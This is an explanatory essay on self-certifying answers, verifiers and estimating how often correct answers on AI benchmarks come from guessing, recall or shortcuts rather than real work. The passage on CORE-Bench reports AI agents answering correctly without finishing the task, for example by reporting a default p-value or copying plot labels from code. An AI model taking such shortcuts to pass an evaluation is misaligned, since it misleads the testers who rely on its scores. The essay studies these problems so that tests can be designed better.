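# Self-certifying answers: when a correct output shows that the work was done

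## What a self-certifying answer is

A self-certifying answer is one that anybody can check from the question and the answer alone, and that a solver is very unlikely to find without doing the work. Mathematicians have long valued such answers, and computer scientists have developed much theory about them. They matter to people who test AI systems because a tester usually sees only the final answer and has to judge from it what the system can do.

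A tester could ask whether 8051 is composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers) or ask for its factors. If the solver answers 83 and 97, the tester can confirm this with one multiplication, after checking that neither factor is 1, which rules out the useless reply 1 × 8051. A bare "yes, it is composite" offers no comparable check and could be a guess. A coin toss would give the right answer half the time, and a solver who calls every odd number of this size composite would be right nearly four times in five.

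The factors also prove more than the "yes" does, since one can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (Brent, 2010), a lecture on testing whether numbers are prime, gives the standard method. By Fermat's little theorem, if *n* is prime and *a* is any whole number, then *a* raised to the power *n* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. A single *a* that breaks this rule therefore proves *n* composite. For example, 2 to the power 8051 leaves remainder 4548 when divided by 8051, but the remainder would be 2 if 8051 were prime. Repeated squaring computes this remainder in about twenty multiplications, without finding the factors 83 and 97.

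In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, was composite, but he could not find a factor. For the next 27 years mathematicians had a correct "yes" to the question of whether the number was composite, but no factors to go with it. In 1903, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, Frank Cole worked out the number on the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same result and sat down without having spoken. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, retells the story for the contrast between the "three years of Sundays" Cole spent finding the factors and the minutes he needed to convince the room.

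The gap widens as the numbers grow. RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two primes, from a set of challenge numbers for codebreakers. Eric Lu at Cognition found its factors in September 2026, using software that AI coding agents helped write and tune. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, or more than thirteen years on one graphics processor, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Deciding whether a number of that size is composite is far faster, and Brent reports under a second for a somewhat longer number on a 1 GHz machine. Checking Lu's factors still takes one multiplication.

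### Decision problems, search problems and witnesses

In computer science, a decision problem is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is 8051 composite?", while a search problem asks for an object with stated properties, such as "Factor 8051." The answer to a search problem is often also a witness, an object that proves a claim when shown. For example, the factor 83 is a witness to the claim that 8051 is composite. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a submitted answer by testing its properties, without needing a stored answer. To check 83, it would only need to divide 8051 by 83. A certificate is any checkable evidence for a claim, including a witness or a formal proof, which is written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

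These ideas underlie NP, a class of decision problems. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The definition puts no limit on how long the certificate takes to find, so a problem can belong to NP even if finding one takes many Sundays, as it did for Cole. The definition also covers only "yes" answers. Proving that no object of the required kind exists is a separate task, and often much harder.

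The first example in *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) is a program that decides whether a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) is bipartite, meaning that its points can be painted in two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A conventional program answers only yes or no. The user cannot tell whether that answer is right or the product of a bug, and McConnell and colleagues doubt that it gives the user any additional information about the graph. They want the program to return the colouring too, which anyone can check line by line. If no colouring exists, it should return a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd.

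The usual method for deciding whether a graph is bipartite already colours the points as it goes, so reporting the colouring takes almost no extra work. By contrast, finding the factors of a 260-digit number takes thousands of GPU-days more than answering "yes". Replacing a decision question with a search question may therefore keep the task the same and provide better evidence, or it may create a different and far harder task. The tester has to check which is true for each problem.

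### Three answer formats

Test questions come in three formats, and Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad can illustrate all of them. It is the opening example in *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed, without overlaps, on a grid of 2025 × 2025 unit squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2112. When the side *n* of the grid is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, so a 25 × 25 grid needs 32 tiles.

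| Format | A question in that format | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-choice | Is the minimum 2025, 2112, 3037 or 4048? | The stored choice |
| Exact-value | What is the minimum? | The reference answer, 2112 |
| Witness | Show 32 tiles on a 25 × 25 grid that meet the conditions. | A verifier that tests for overlaps, counts the tiles and counts the gaps in every row and column |

In a closed-choice format, such as multiple choice or yes/no, the solver picks from a short list of given answers. In an exact-value format, the solver supplies a number or formula, and the grader compares it with the stored correct answer, called the reference answer. In a witness format, the solver supplies an object and a verifier tests it.

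Moving from closed choice to an exact value removes most of the luck. It does not remove the need for somebody to have solved the problem already. A grader who has not worked out the minimum cannot tell 2112 from 2113, and a grader with a wrong reference answer will mark a correct solver down. A witness is different in kind, because the person checking it need not know the answer. A grader who has never solved the tiling problem can still run a finger along 25 rows and 25 columns and count to 32. (That shows that 32 tiles are enough. It leaves open whether 31 might be.)

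*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a test for language models built from questions like this. In one of them, the solver has to find an *n* × *n* matrix, a square table of numbers, with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and rank at most 3. (The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others.) The verifier checks the dimensions, the diagonal, the other entries and the rank, and it contains no solution. Putting (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j* works for every *n*, but a solver who finds another valid matrix also gets full marks, which a list of stored answers could hardly have allowed for.

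Omni-MATH, an earlier benchmark, uses the exact-value format for a 2022 Olympiad problem about filling an *n* × *n* grid, and accepts the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 as the answer. Balunović and colleagues instead require the solver to produce a grid that attains that value, which they consider significantly harder.

Since a verifier needs no stored solution, a tester can set questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI does this with a collection of open mathematical problems, each with its own verifier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some of the verifiers are very simple and check, for example, that certain whole numbers satisfy an equation. A verifier can also measure how good an answer is when the best possible answer is unknown. For one task in *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) asked current models to build the largest graph they could in which no point has more than four neighbours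 and any two points are at most five steps apart. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted a graph with 203 points. The largest published graph has 364, and the true maximum is unknown. The verifier could still confirm that the 203-point graph met both conditions and score it 203/364, or about 0.56.

The line between an exact value and a witness is not quite as sharp as it looks in the table. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark that uses both kinds of grading. Some of its problems require an exact formula that no one has found for a quantity whose decimal value is known to high precision. The grader evaluates the submitted formula and compares its digits with the known value. So a reference answer can exist before the solution does, though somebody still had to compute it.

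### Cheap to check and hard to guess

A self-certifying answer must be both easy to verify and good evidence that the work was done. The first property does not guarantee the second.

Fermat's test supplies an answer that is easy to check but also easy to guess. Suppose the question were "Give a number *a* that proves 8051 composite by Fermat's test." A verifier can check any reply in a few dozen multiplications. But all except six of the 8,048 numbers from 2 to 8,049 are correct answers, so a solver who picked one at random would almost certainly be right. Brent explains that for any odd composite number, more than three quarters of the values of *a* that a solver might pick at random prove it composite under the Rabin–Miller algorithm, a refined version of the test. A factor also proves a number composite and is quicker to check than a value of *a*, but it takes much longer to find. A table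 on Daniel Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, puts the time to find a Fermat-type certificate at about the same as the time to check it, and rates the search for a factor "very slow".

The matrix question has the same weakness at small sizes. When *n* is 2, the rank condition rules nothing out, because a 2 × 2 matrix cannot have a rank above 2. Any two positive numbers then complete a correct answer. Balunović and colleagues generally left such degenerate versions out of their test, because a verifier would still accept correct answers to them, but those answers would not show that the work was done.

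The reverse case is an answer that is hard to guess but also hard to check. Suppose the question is how many ways a map of sixty regions can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbours match. The count can easily run to ten digits or more, so nobody will guess it by luck. But no general shortcut is known for telling the right count from a wrong one of about the same size, so a grader has to count again or look up an earlier count. If the question had asked for one such colouring, the grader could have checked it border by border in a minute.

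The factors of RSA-260 have both properties. The factors of 8051 are a borderline case, so 8051 is only a toy example. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and only 24 primes lie below the square root of 8051. A solver who divided by one of them at random would find the factors one time in 24. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of work than one that could be guessed by tossing a coin, but it is far from proof.

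### Why AI testers care

When a model gets 80% on a test, people infer that it can do most problems of that kind. This inference holds only if correct answers mostly come from doing the problems. Graders can seldom check this because, as Balunović and colleagues point out, most mathematics benchmarks compare a final number or expression with a fixed reference answer. They list guessing and memorisation among the reasons such benchmarks stop being informative. For their own test, they generally avoided problems whose result was a single integer and preferred those with a large space of possible objects.

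In the tiling problem, a model can reach the correct answer without a proof. The minimum for grids of side 4, 9, 16 and 25 is 5, 12, 21 and 32. Each of these is four less than a perfect square, and a model that noticed the pattern could extend it to 2112 without knowing why it holds. An exact-value grader would give that model the same mark as one with a complete proof. Zhang and colleagues write that answer-only benchmarks are easy to run at scale but reveal little about whether the model has a valid argument.

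Their own test therefore grades a written proof and, on half of its problems, also requires a witness. When a highly rated proof came with a witness that the verifier rejected, they often found a gap at the same point in the proof, where the model had asserted that a suitable object existed or had described it too loosely for anyone to build. A witness that passes rules out this kind of gap, but it doesn't show whether the model found the object by insight, from memory or by trying every possibility.

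## How much a correct answer proves

A tester who sees a correct answer wants to know how likely it is that the solver did the work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the result in odds (odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 4/5):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(correct | work done) / P(correct | work not done)

The prior odds are the tester's odds, before seeing the answer, that the solver does the work on a question like this one. The posterior odds are the tester's odds after seeing the answer. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a correct answer is from a solver who did the work than from one who didn't.

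Suppose that the tester starts at even odds that the solver did the work, that a solver who does the work always gets the answer right, and that a solver who doesn't can only guess. The top of the fraction is then 1, and the bottom is the guess rate, the probability that a solver gives the correct answer without doing the intended work. With a guess rate of 1/2, a correct answer raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A guess rate of 1/4 gives 4 to 1, or 80%, and 1/1000 gives 1000 to 1, or 99.9%.

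Solvers who do the work also make mistakes. If they are right only nine times in ten, the ratio falls from 4 to 3.6 for a four-option question and from 1000 to 900 for the 1-in-1000 question. Both changes are small compared with the gap between 4 and 1000, so a designer who wants stronger evidence should usually start by lowering the guess rate.

Even odds are generous for a hard question. If the tester thinks the solver can do only one such question in fifty, the prior odds that it did the work are 1 to 49. A correct answer to a four-option question raises the odds only to 4 to 49, a chance of under 8%, so the solver probably guessed. With a guess rate of 1/1000, a correct answer would raise the chance to about 95%.

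Several correct answers can together be strong evidence that the work was done, even if each is weak evidence alone. Five correct answers to four-option questions are 4⁵, or 1024, times as likely from a solver who did the work on all five as from one who guessed independently on each. That independence can easily fail. If the longest option is always right, a solver who has noticed this will get all five without doing the work, so the fifth correct answer adds almost no evidence to the first.

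### Other ways to be right without the work

A solver can reach a correct answer without doing the intended work in four ways: guessing it, recalling it from training data, looking it up, or trying candidates until one fits, as when somebody factors 8051 by dividing it by one prime after another. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the sum, over these four routes, of the chance that the solver takes the route multiplied by the chance that the route leads to the right answer.

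A model that does no work on 100 four-option questions, but remembers the answers to five and guesses the other 95, gets about 29 right, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.5. If the tester instead asks for exact values, which the model guesses correctly one time in 1000, it gets about 5.1 right and the ratio rises to just under 20. The ratio can't exceed 20 however hard the answers are to guess, because the model still answers five questions correctly from memory.

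Changing the answer format mainly lowers the chance of guessing correctly. A model that has memorised a published graph colouring can reproduce it about as easily as a memorised multiple-choice answer. Rewording the question may disturb recall a little, but search can become easier, because a solver can test its own candidates against the conditions a verifier would use.

The recall and lookup terms can be large. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and had a language model judge whether each question appeared there in the same or nearly the same words. It found 47% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Compared with human annotators, the method missed far more copies than it wrongly reported, so the true share is probably higher. Models also scored better on the questions that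 were online, though some of that gap may exist because questions that people copy around the web are easier.

Asking the same question again with different options can expose a guess. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 variants of each of 1,273 five-option medical questions by shuffling, removing or replacing the wrong options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was inconsistent across the variants on about 14% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This figure may overstate the share of lucky guesses, because a new "none of the above" option can confuse a solver who knows the answer. The test also can't detect recall, because a model that had memorised the right answer could pass all 26 variants.

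### How many correct answers are guesses

A similar calculation works for a whole test. Let *s* be the solve rate, the share of questions on which the model does the work and gets the answer right. On the remaining 1 − *s* it guesses, with guess rate *g*. Work then accounts for a share *s* of all the questions, and lucky guesses for a share *g*(1 − *s*), so the guessed share of the correct answers is

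*g*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *g*(1 − *s*))

If guesses are right 5% of the time, a model that can solve 2% of 1,000 questions gets 20 right by solving them and 49 of the other 980 right by luck, so 71% of its 69 correct answers are guesses. A model that can solve 80% gets 800 right by solving them and 10 by luck, so only about 1% of its correct answers are guesses.

| Guess rate | Solve rate 2% | Solve rate 20% | Solve rate 80% |
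|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 96% | 67% | 11% |
| 1/4 | 92% | 50% | 6% |
| 5% | 71% | 17% | 1% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Each entry is the share of correct answers that were guessed. It follows from Bayes' rule with prior odds of *s* to 1 − *s* and a likelihood ratio of 1/*g*. Correct guesses outnumber real solutions when *s* is below *g*/(1 + *g*), which is roughly *g* when *g* is small.

Guessing therefore does the most damage on the hardest tests. Benchmark designers often look for questions that current models mostly fail, which puts the models in the left-hand column, where even a 5% guess rate removes most of the evidence a correct answer provides. Guessing also hides progress. At that guess rate, a model whose solve rate triples from 2% to 6% sees its score rise from 6.9% to 10.7%, an increase of only about half. Repeated attempts at the same question make the problem worse, because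 they raise the chance that at least one guess is correct.

The formula assumes that every question is equally guessable and that every solver is either working or guessing, but real tests are less uniform. Suppose a benchmark's average guess rate is 5% because one question in ten can be guessed half the time and the others are almost impossible to guess. Nearly all the lucky answers then come from that tenth, and a tester can fix the benchmark by finding and rewriting only those questions.

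### The likeliest answer matters more than the number of answers

If a guesser has no reason to prefer any answer over the others, the guess rate *g* is 1 divided by the number of possible answers. It is 1/2 for a yes/no question and 1/1000 for a question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the guesser has reason to think some answers are more likely than others, they pick the most likely one, and *g* is the probability of that answer.

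The yes/no question about 8051 breaks the rule because "composite" is a much safer guess than "prime". The rule can also fail when there are many possible answers. If 1 is the correct answer to a tenth of the questions in a set, a model that always replies "1" scores 10%, as it would by guessing on ten-option questions, even if there are 1,000 possible replies.

Averages are misleading here too. A question might have a million possible answers, one with probability 1/2 and the others equally likely. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of average unpredictability, is then about 11 bits, the same as for 2,000 equally likely answers. But someone who always gives the likeliest answer is right half the time. The relevant measure is min-entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likeliest answer's probability, which here is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss.

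The relevant probabilities are those a guesser would assign to the possible answers after reading the question. A solver who has spotted the pattern in the small grids of the Olympiad tiling problem will usually guess 2112, even though the answer could be any of millions of whole numbers. The guess rate therefore depends on the guessing strategy, and a designer should worry about the best low-effort strategy that a solver is likely to find.

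### One graph in four formats

The Petersen graph has ten points. Five form a pentagon, five form a five-pointed star inside it, and a line joins each corner of the pentagon to one tip of the star. That makes 15 lines, with three meeting at every point. A proper colouring gives each point a colour so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With three colours, there are exactly 120 such colourings.

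The correct answer to "Is there a proper colouring with three colours?" is yes, and a coin toss would give that answer half the time. A solver who knows Brooks's theorem can do better without colouring anything, because under the theorem a graph with at most three lines at each point needs no more than three colours, unless it contains four points that are all joined to one another.

The answer to the question "What is the smallest number of colours that allows a proper colouring?" is the chromatic number, which is 3 here. A blind guess from 1 to 10 is five times less likely to be right than a guess at the first question, but anybody who notices two facts can narrow the range to 3 or 4. Two colours can't work, because the pentagon is a loop with an odd number of lines. Four colours always work, because a solver who colours the points one at a time never finds more than three colours on a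 point's neighbours. A guess between 3 and 4 has an even chance of being right, the same as a guess at the first question.

The answer to "How many proper colourings with three colours are there?" could be any number up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is the number of ways to colour ten points with three colours if lines don't matter. It has to be a multiple of six, since permuting the three colours turns each proper colouring into five others. That leaves more than 9,800 candidates, so a blind guess is very unlikely to be right. An informed guess has a better chance, because the correct answer, 120, is also the number of symmetries of the graph, which many textbooks mention. A solver who confuses the two counts gets full marks by mistake. A solver could also rely on recall, because reference works print the polynomial that gives the number of colourings.

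If the task is to give a proper colouring of the graph's ten points with three colours, a verifier only has to check the 15 lines. Of the 59,049 possible colourings, 120 are proper, so a solver who colours the points at random succeeds about 0.2% of the time, or one time in 492. That is twenty times the chance of blindly guessing how many proper colourings there are, but remembering that there are 120 doesn't help the solver find one.

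A solver that takes a little care when guessing can greatly lower the likelihood ratio. The pentagon on its own has 30 proper colourings, and so does the star. Suppose the solver picks one of each at random, colouring the two loops properly but ignoring the five lines between them. It is then choosing among 900 colourings, which include all 120 proper colourings of the whole graph. It succeeds 13% of the time, and the likelihood ratio drops from 492 to 7.5.

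Allowing more colours makes a proper colouring easier to guess, even though it increases the number of possible answers. With four colours, 12,960 of the 1,048,576 possible colourings are proper, so a random colouring passes 1.2% of the time. With ten colours, about one in five of the ten billion possible colourings is proper. A witness is hard to guess only if valid witnesses are rare, so a designer has to estimate how rare they are before trusting a witness question more than a multiple-choice one.

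### The correction for guessing

Examiners worried about lucky answers long before language models existed. The review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* traces one remedy, for true/false questions, to 1920: subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. The general version for questions with *C* options is

corrected score = *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers and *W* the number of wrong ones. The reasoning is that a person who guesses blindly among *C* options gets one right for every *C* − 1 wrong, so the wrong answers reveal how many of the right ones were luck. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, works through a test of 50 five-option questions on which somebody gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. Twelve wrong guesses imply three lucky ones, so the corrected score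 is 22.

Testers of AI models use the same idea. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, has questions with different numbers of options and scores each one as (*a* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*), where *K* is the number of options and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer to a four-option question loses 1/3, as in the older formula, so uniform guessing averages zero. In the second study of *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), scores on four of the six benchmarks are also corrected using 1/*K*.

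If a model answers every question, the correction recovers its solve rate from the raw score, assuming *g* is 1/*C*. A model that scores 40% on a four-option test gets a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. This agrees with the table above, where half of the correct answers are guesses when the solve rate is 20% and the guess rate is 1/4.

All of this assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. Lord (1974) called this assumption "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. People often know enough to rule out an option or two. In another of Frary's examples, someone doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option in each. On average, that person would get five right and ten wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. Frary considers "correction" a misnomer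 because the corrected score doesn't estimate what people would have scored without guessing.

Language models don't choose at random either. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, collected the preferences of 189 models among the options of 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They ranked the models using only the wrong answers, and the ranking closely matched the one from the full data (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). This worked because stronger and weaker models tend to choose different wrong options. If models picked uniformly when they didn't know an answer, their choice of wrong option would be unrelated to their ability.

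The error matters most when the options contain hints about the answer. Suppose a model can't solve any of the questions on a four-option test but can use these hints to be right 40% of the time. The correction gives a solve rate of 20% instead of zero, because the formula uses a guess rate of 1/4 when the real rate is 40%. A tester has to measure the guess rate, since the number of options doesn't determine it.

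The correction also doesn't remove luck from the results. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams with five-option questions in which every candidate answers everything. They compared plain scoring, the correction above and a harsher rule that deducts a full point for each wrong answer. When they set the pass marks to match, all three rules passed and failed exactly the same candidates, because each score is a stretched and shifted version of the others. Adding questions did help. A candidate who knew 45% of the material, when passing was meant to require 50%, passed 24% of the time with 100 questions and 9% with 300.

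A penalty for wrong answers can do more if the solver is free to leave questions blank. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend this combination for language models, partly because it rewards a model that can identify the questions it can't answer. But the classical penalty is too small to discourage a blind guess, which is then worth zero on average, the same as a blank. A designer who wants models to abstain needs a larger penalty.

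### The guessing parameter

The correction uses one guess rate for all questions with the same number of options. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can give each question its own. It estimates the ability of every test taker and the properties of every question together, from the full record of who got what right. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, gives the three-parameter version. The probability that somebody of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

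P(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−1.7*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates more able people from less able ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines the guessing parameter *c* as the probability that someone answers correctly when the question is much too difficult for them.

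The formula has the same form as *s* + *g*(1 − *s*), where the guess rate *g* is *c* and the solve rate *s* rises with ability. One of Harris's questions has *a* = 1.12, *b* = 1.21 and *c* = 0.12. A test taker of ability 1, one standard deviation above average, gets it right 47% of the time, and if *c* really is the rate of lucky guesses, about 15% of those correct answers are guesses. At ability −1, the chance of a correct answer is 13%, and about 89% of the correct answers are guesses. So a correct answer to this question is decent evidence that the stronger test taker solved it, but nearly worthless as evidence that the weaker one did.

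Harris suggests that a floor of zero might suit questions where people supply the answer instead of selecting it. That is reasonable when the answer is a count in the thousands, but too low when it is a chromatic number, which is often small enough to guess.

The main practical difficulty is estimating *c*. Only solvers far too weak for a question reveal its floor, and a data set may contain few of them. In Harris's simulated data, with 3,000 test takers and known true values, the standard software of the day estimated a floor of 0.20 for a question whose real floor was 0.12, and 0.10 for one whose real floor was 0.05. People testing AI models usually have far fewer than 3,000 of them. They could avoid estimating *c* by setting it to one over the number of options, but that would again assume blind guessing.

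The three-parameter model also sets the same minimum chance of a correct answer on a question for everybody, although two language models may guess in different ways. Fei and colleagues replace this minimum with a term that grows as a question gets harder relative to a language model's ability, and they give each language model its own preferences among the option positions to fall back on. Their full model correctly predicted whether a language model would get an unseen question right 84.0% of the time, against 82.3% for the three-parameter model. Without the guessing term, the figure is still 83.8%, so most of the gain comes from other parts of their model. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning and read each language model's preferences from the first token after the question, so their results describe immediate answers, and a language model that reasons for an hour before it guesses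 may behave quite differently.

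## Measuring how easily a test's answers can be guessed

A tester can measure a guess rate by withholding something that the intended work requires, such as the question, an image or the chance to reason, and counting how many answers are still correct. The easiest check withholds everything and doesn't need a model. Others take more work but detect cues that the easier ones miss. Each check measures the guess rate for only one strategy, so a low result on one doesn't rule out a high result on another.

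### Giving the same answer every time

The first check needs only the answer key. The tester finds the most common correct answer (a letter on a multiple-choice test, a number on an exact-value test) and calculates what a solver would score by always giving it. Simple rules such as "pick the longest option" are worth trying at the same time.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested simple guessing rules on 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for judges in Ukraine. Always answering A scored 28.9%, and picking the option with the most words scored 30.1%. Neither is far above the 25% expected by chance.

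Vietnam's school-leaving exams are easier to exploit. Since 2025, most of them have included four questions that each consist of four true/false statements. A candidate gets 0.1 points for judging one statement in a question correctly, 0.25 for two, 0.5 for three and 1 for all four. Tossing a coin for each statement earns 0.306 points per question on average, or about 1.2 of the exam's ten points across the four questions.

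Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, found a better strategy that still requires no reading. For each of 20 exams from 2025 and 2026, they used the answer keys of the other 19 to choose one string of answers to repeat on every question. The string "true, true, false, false" earned between 1.1 and 2.4 points out of ten and scored higher than coin flipping on 18 exams. It was correct for 14.5% of the questions, compared with 6.25% for each of the 16 possible strings in a balanced key.

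Choosing the string from other exams prevents chance patterns in one exam's answers from inflating the score. On a 100-question test with four options and randomly placed answers, the best single letter scores about 30%, because one letter usually comes up more often than the others by chance. A tester who picks the letter and scores it on the same questions will therefore find a weakness that the test doesn't have.

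Real guessers may also favour a different answer from the one that is most often correct. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) studied true/false polls from an online course in India. "False" was correct 54.6% of the time, so always answering "false" would have scored better than flipping a coin. But 77% of the students leaned towards "true". They got 77% of the questions right when the answer was "true" and 64% when it was "false", and the gap remained after controlling for question type. A correct "false" from one of these students is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a correct "true".

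### Showing the options without the question

Most of the clues in the Ukrainian examination were in the wording of the options, and a test-taker who gives a constant answer can't use them. To find such clues, a tester gives a model the options without the question and asks it to choose. The model's score is called the options-only accuracy.

Ovcharov ran this check with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, showing it each set of options eight times in shuffled orders. The model was right 38.3% of the time, and its correct answers were concentrated on certain questions. It chose the correct option all eight times on 1,419 questions (11.8%), compared with about 0.2 questions expected by chance. It was never right on another 29.3%.

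One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. Two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions", which is the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, and "perform various everyday transactions", which changes one word. A reader who knows the code can tell which is genuine without seeing the question. A simple text search works badly, though. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option and chose an option only if it was the only one of the four to appear. This got 12.8% of the questions right, because the search usually found several options or none.

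A model's preference for certain answer positions can look like knowledge of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had an options-only accuracy of 29.2% on a large subset of these questions. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other letter, so this preference alone would have given it an accuracy of 28.7%.

The cleanest way to remove this effect is to run every question four times, with the correct option in each position once. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct option in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position. The four rates add up to 100%, so its average accuracy is 25%, no matter how unevenly it picks among the positions. Anything above 25% has to come from the content. On 400 questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct option came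 first and 65% when it came last, and its average across all four positions was 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right about half the time in every position.

Memory is another possible explanation, because the question bank has been public since 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which would be hard to do from legal knowledge alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the questions before. It was no better at choosing the correct option blind on those questions than on the rest, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

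Running the check on questions where it should find nothing is also useful. LEXam, a benchmark drawn from Swiss law exams, has four-option questions whose options only point to statements in the question, as in "i and iii". Without the question, these options contain nothing a model could recognise as correct. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on 1,655 of these questions, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

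### When the model works out the missing question

High options-only accuracy doesn't always mean that a model relied on superficial cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks and read 180 of the reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before answering. In some traces, the model relied on a superficial cue, for example by picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

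Balepur and colleagues turned this into a stricter test for their BenchMarker audit. Three models try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A question counts as having a shortcut only if the majority picks the correct option and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the options alone were enough to answer 83% of the questions, but only 6% had a shortcut by this definition.

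The figure a tester should use depends on the work the question was meant to require. A model that reconstructs a factual question and answers it has shown that it knows the fact. But if a question was meant to require a long derivation, a model could reconstruct the question and recognise the most plausible result without doing the derivation. For a test of reasoning, the 83% is therefore closer to the relevant guess rate.

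Reasoning doesn't help models much when they can't see the question. In the study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, turning reasoning on improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the whole question, and in 15 of 36 when they had only the options. Since reasoning still helped in those 15 cases, a tester should run the options-only check with reasoning on and with it off.

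### Removing the context

Some questions come with material the solver is supposed to use, such as a passage, an image or a set of data. The tester can remove this material and see how often the model is still right. Those correct answers must come from general knowledge, cues in the question or a sensible default guess.

In CORE-Bench, AI agents rerun the code behind published research and report the results. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found that many of the benchmark's answers were labels, axis names or colours from a small set of likely candidates. In some cases an agent correctly reported a p-value as "<0.05" without finishing the task, because scientific papers so often report p-values that way.

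Removing the material piece by piece gives more information than removing it all at once. One CORE-Bench task required the agent to run three programs and read two line labels from the final plot. The labels were written in the plotting program, so the agent could copy them without running anything. Removing only the data would have exposed this problem, because the agent could still have answered, while removing all the files would have hidden it.

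For the same reason, this check misses guesses that use part of the context. In another task, an agent couldn't read a plot, but it noticed that the data covered only two countries and guessed one of them. Without the data, it would have had to choose among all the countries in the world.

### Asking for an answer without reasoning

When a question has no answer options and no context, a tester can turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning and ask for the answer immediately, several times. If the model is often right, the answer is easy to guess, the model has memorized it, or the problem is so easy that the model can solve it without writing out steps.

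The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a language model from Moonshot AI, describes a filter of this kind for training problems. The training rewarded correct final answers, so a lucky guess could have reinforced faulty reasoning. The team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For general question-answering problems, they had a model guess the answer without reasoning and dropped the problem if any of eight guesses was correct. They found that eight guesses were enough to remove most of the problems that were too easy to guess.

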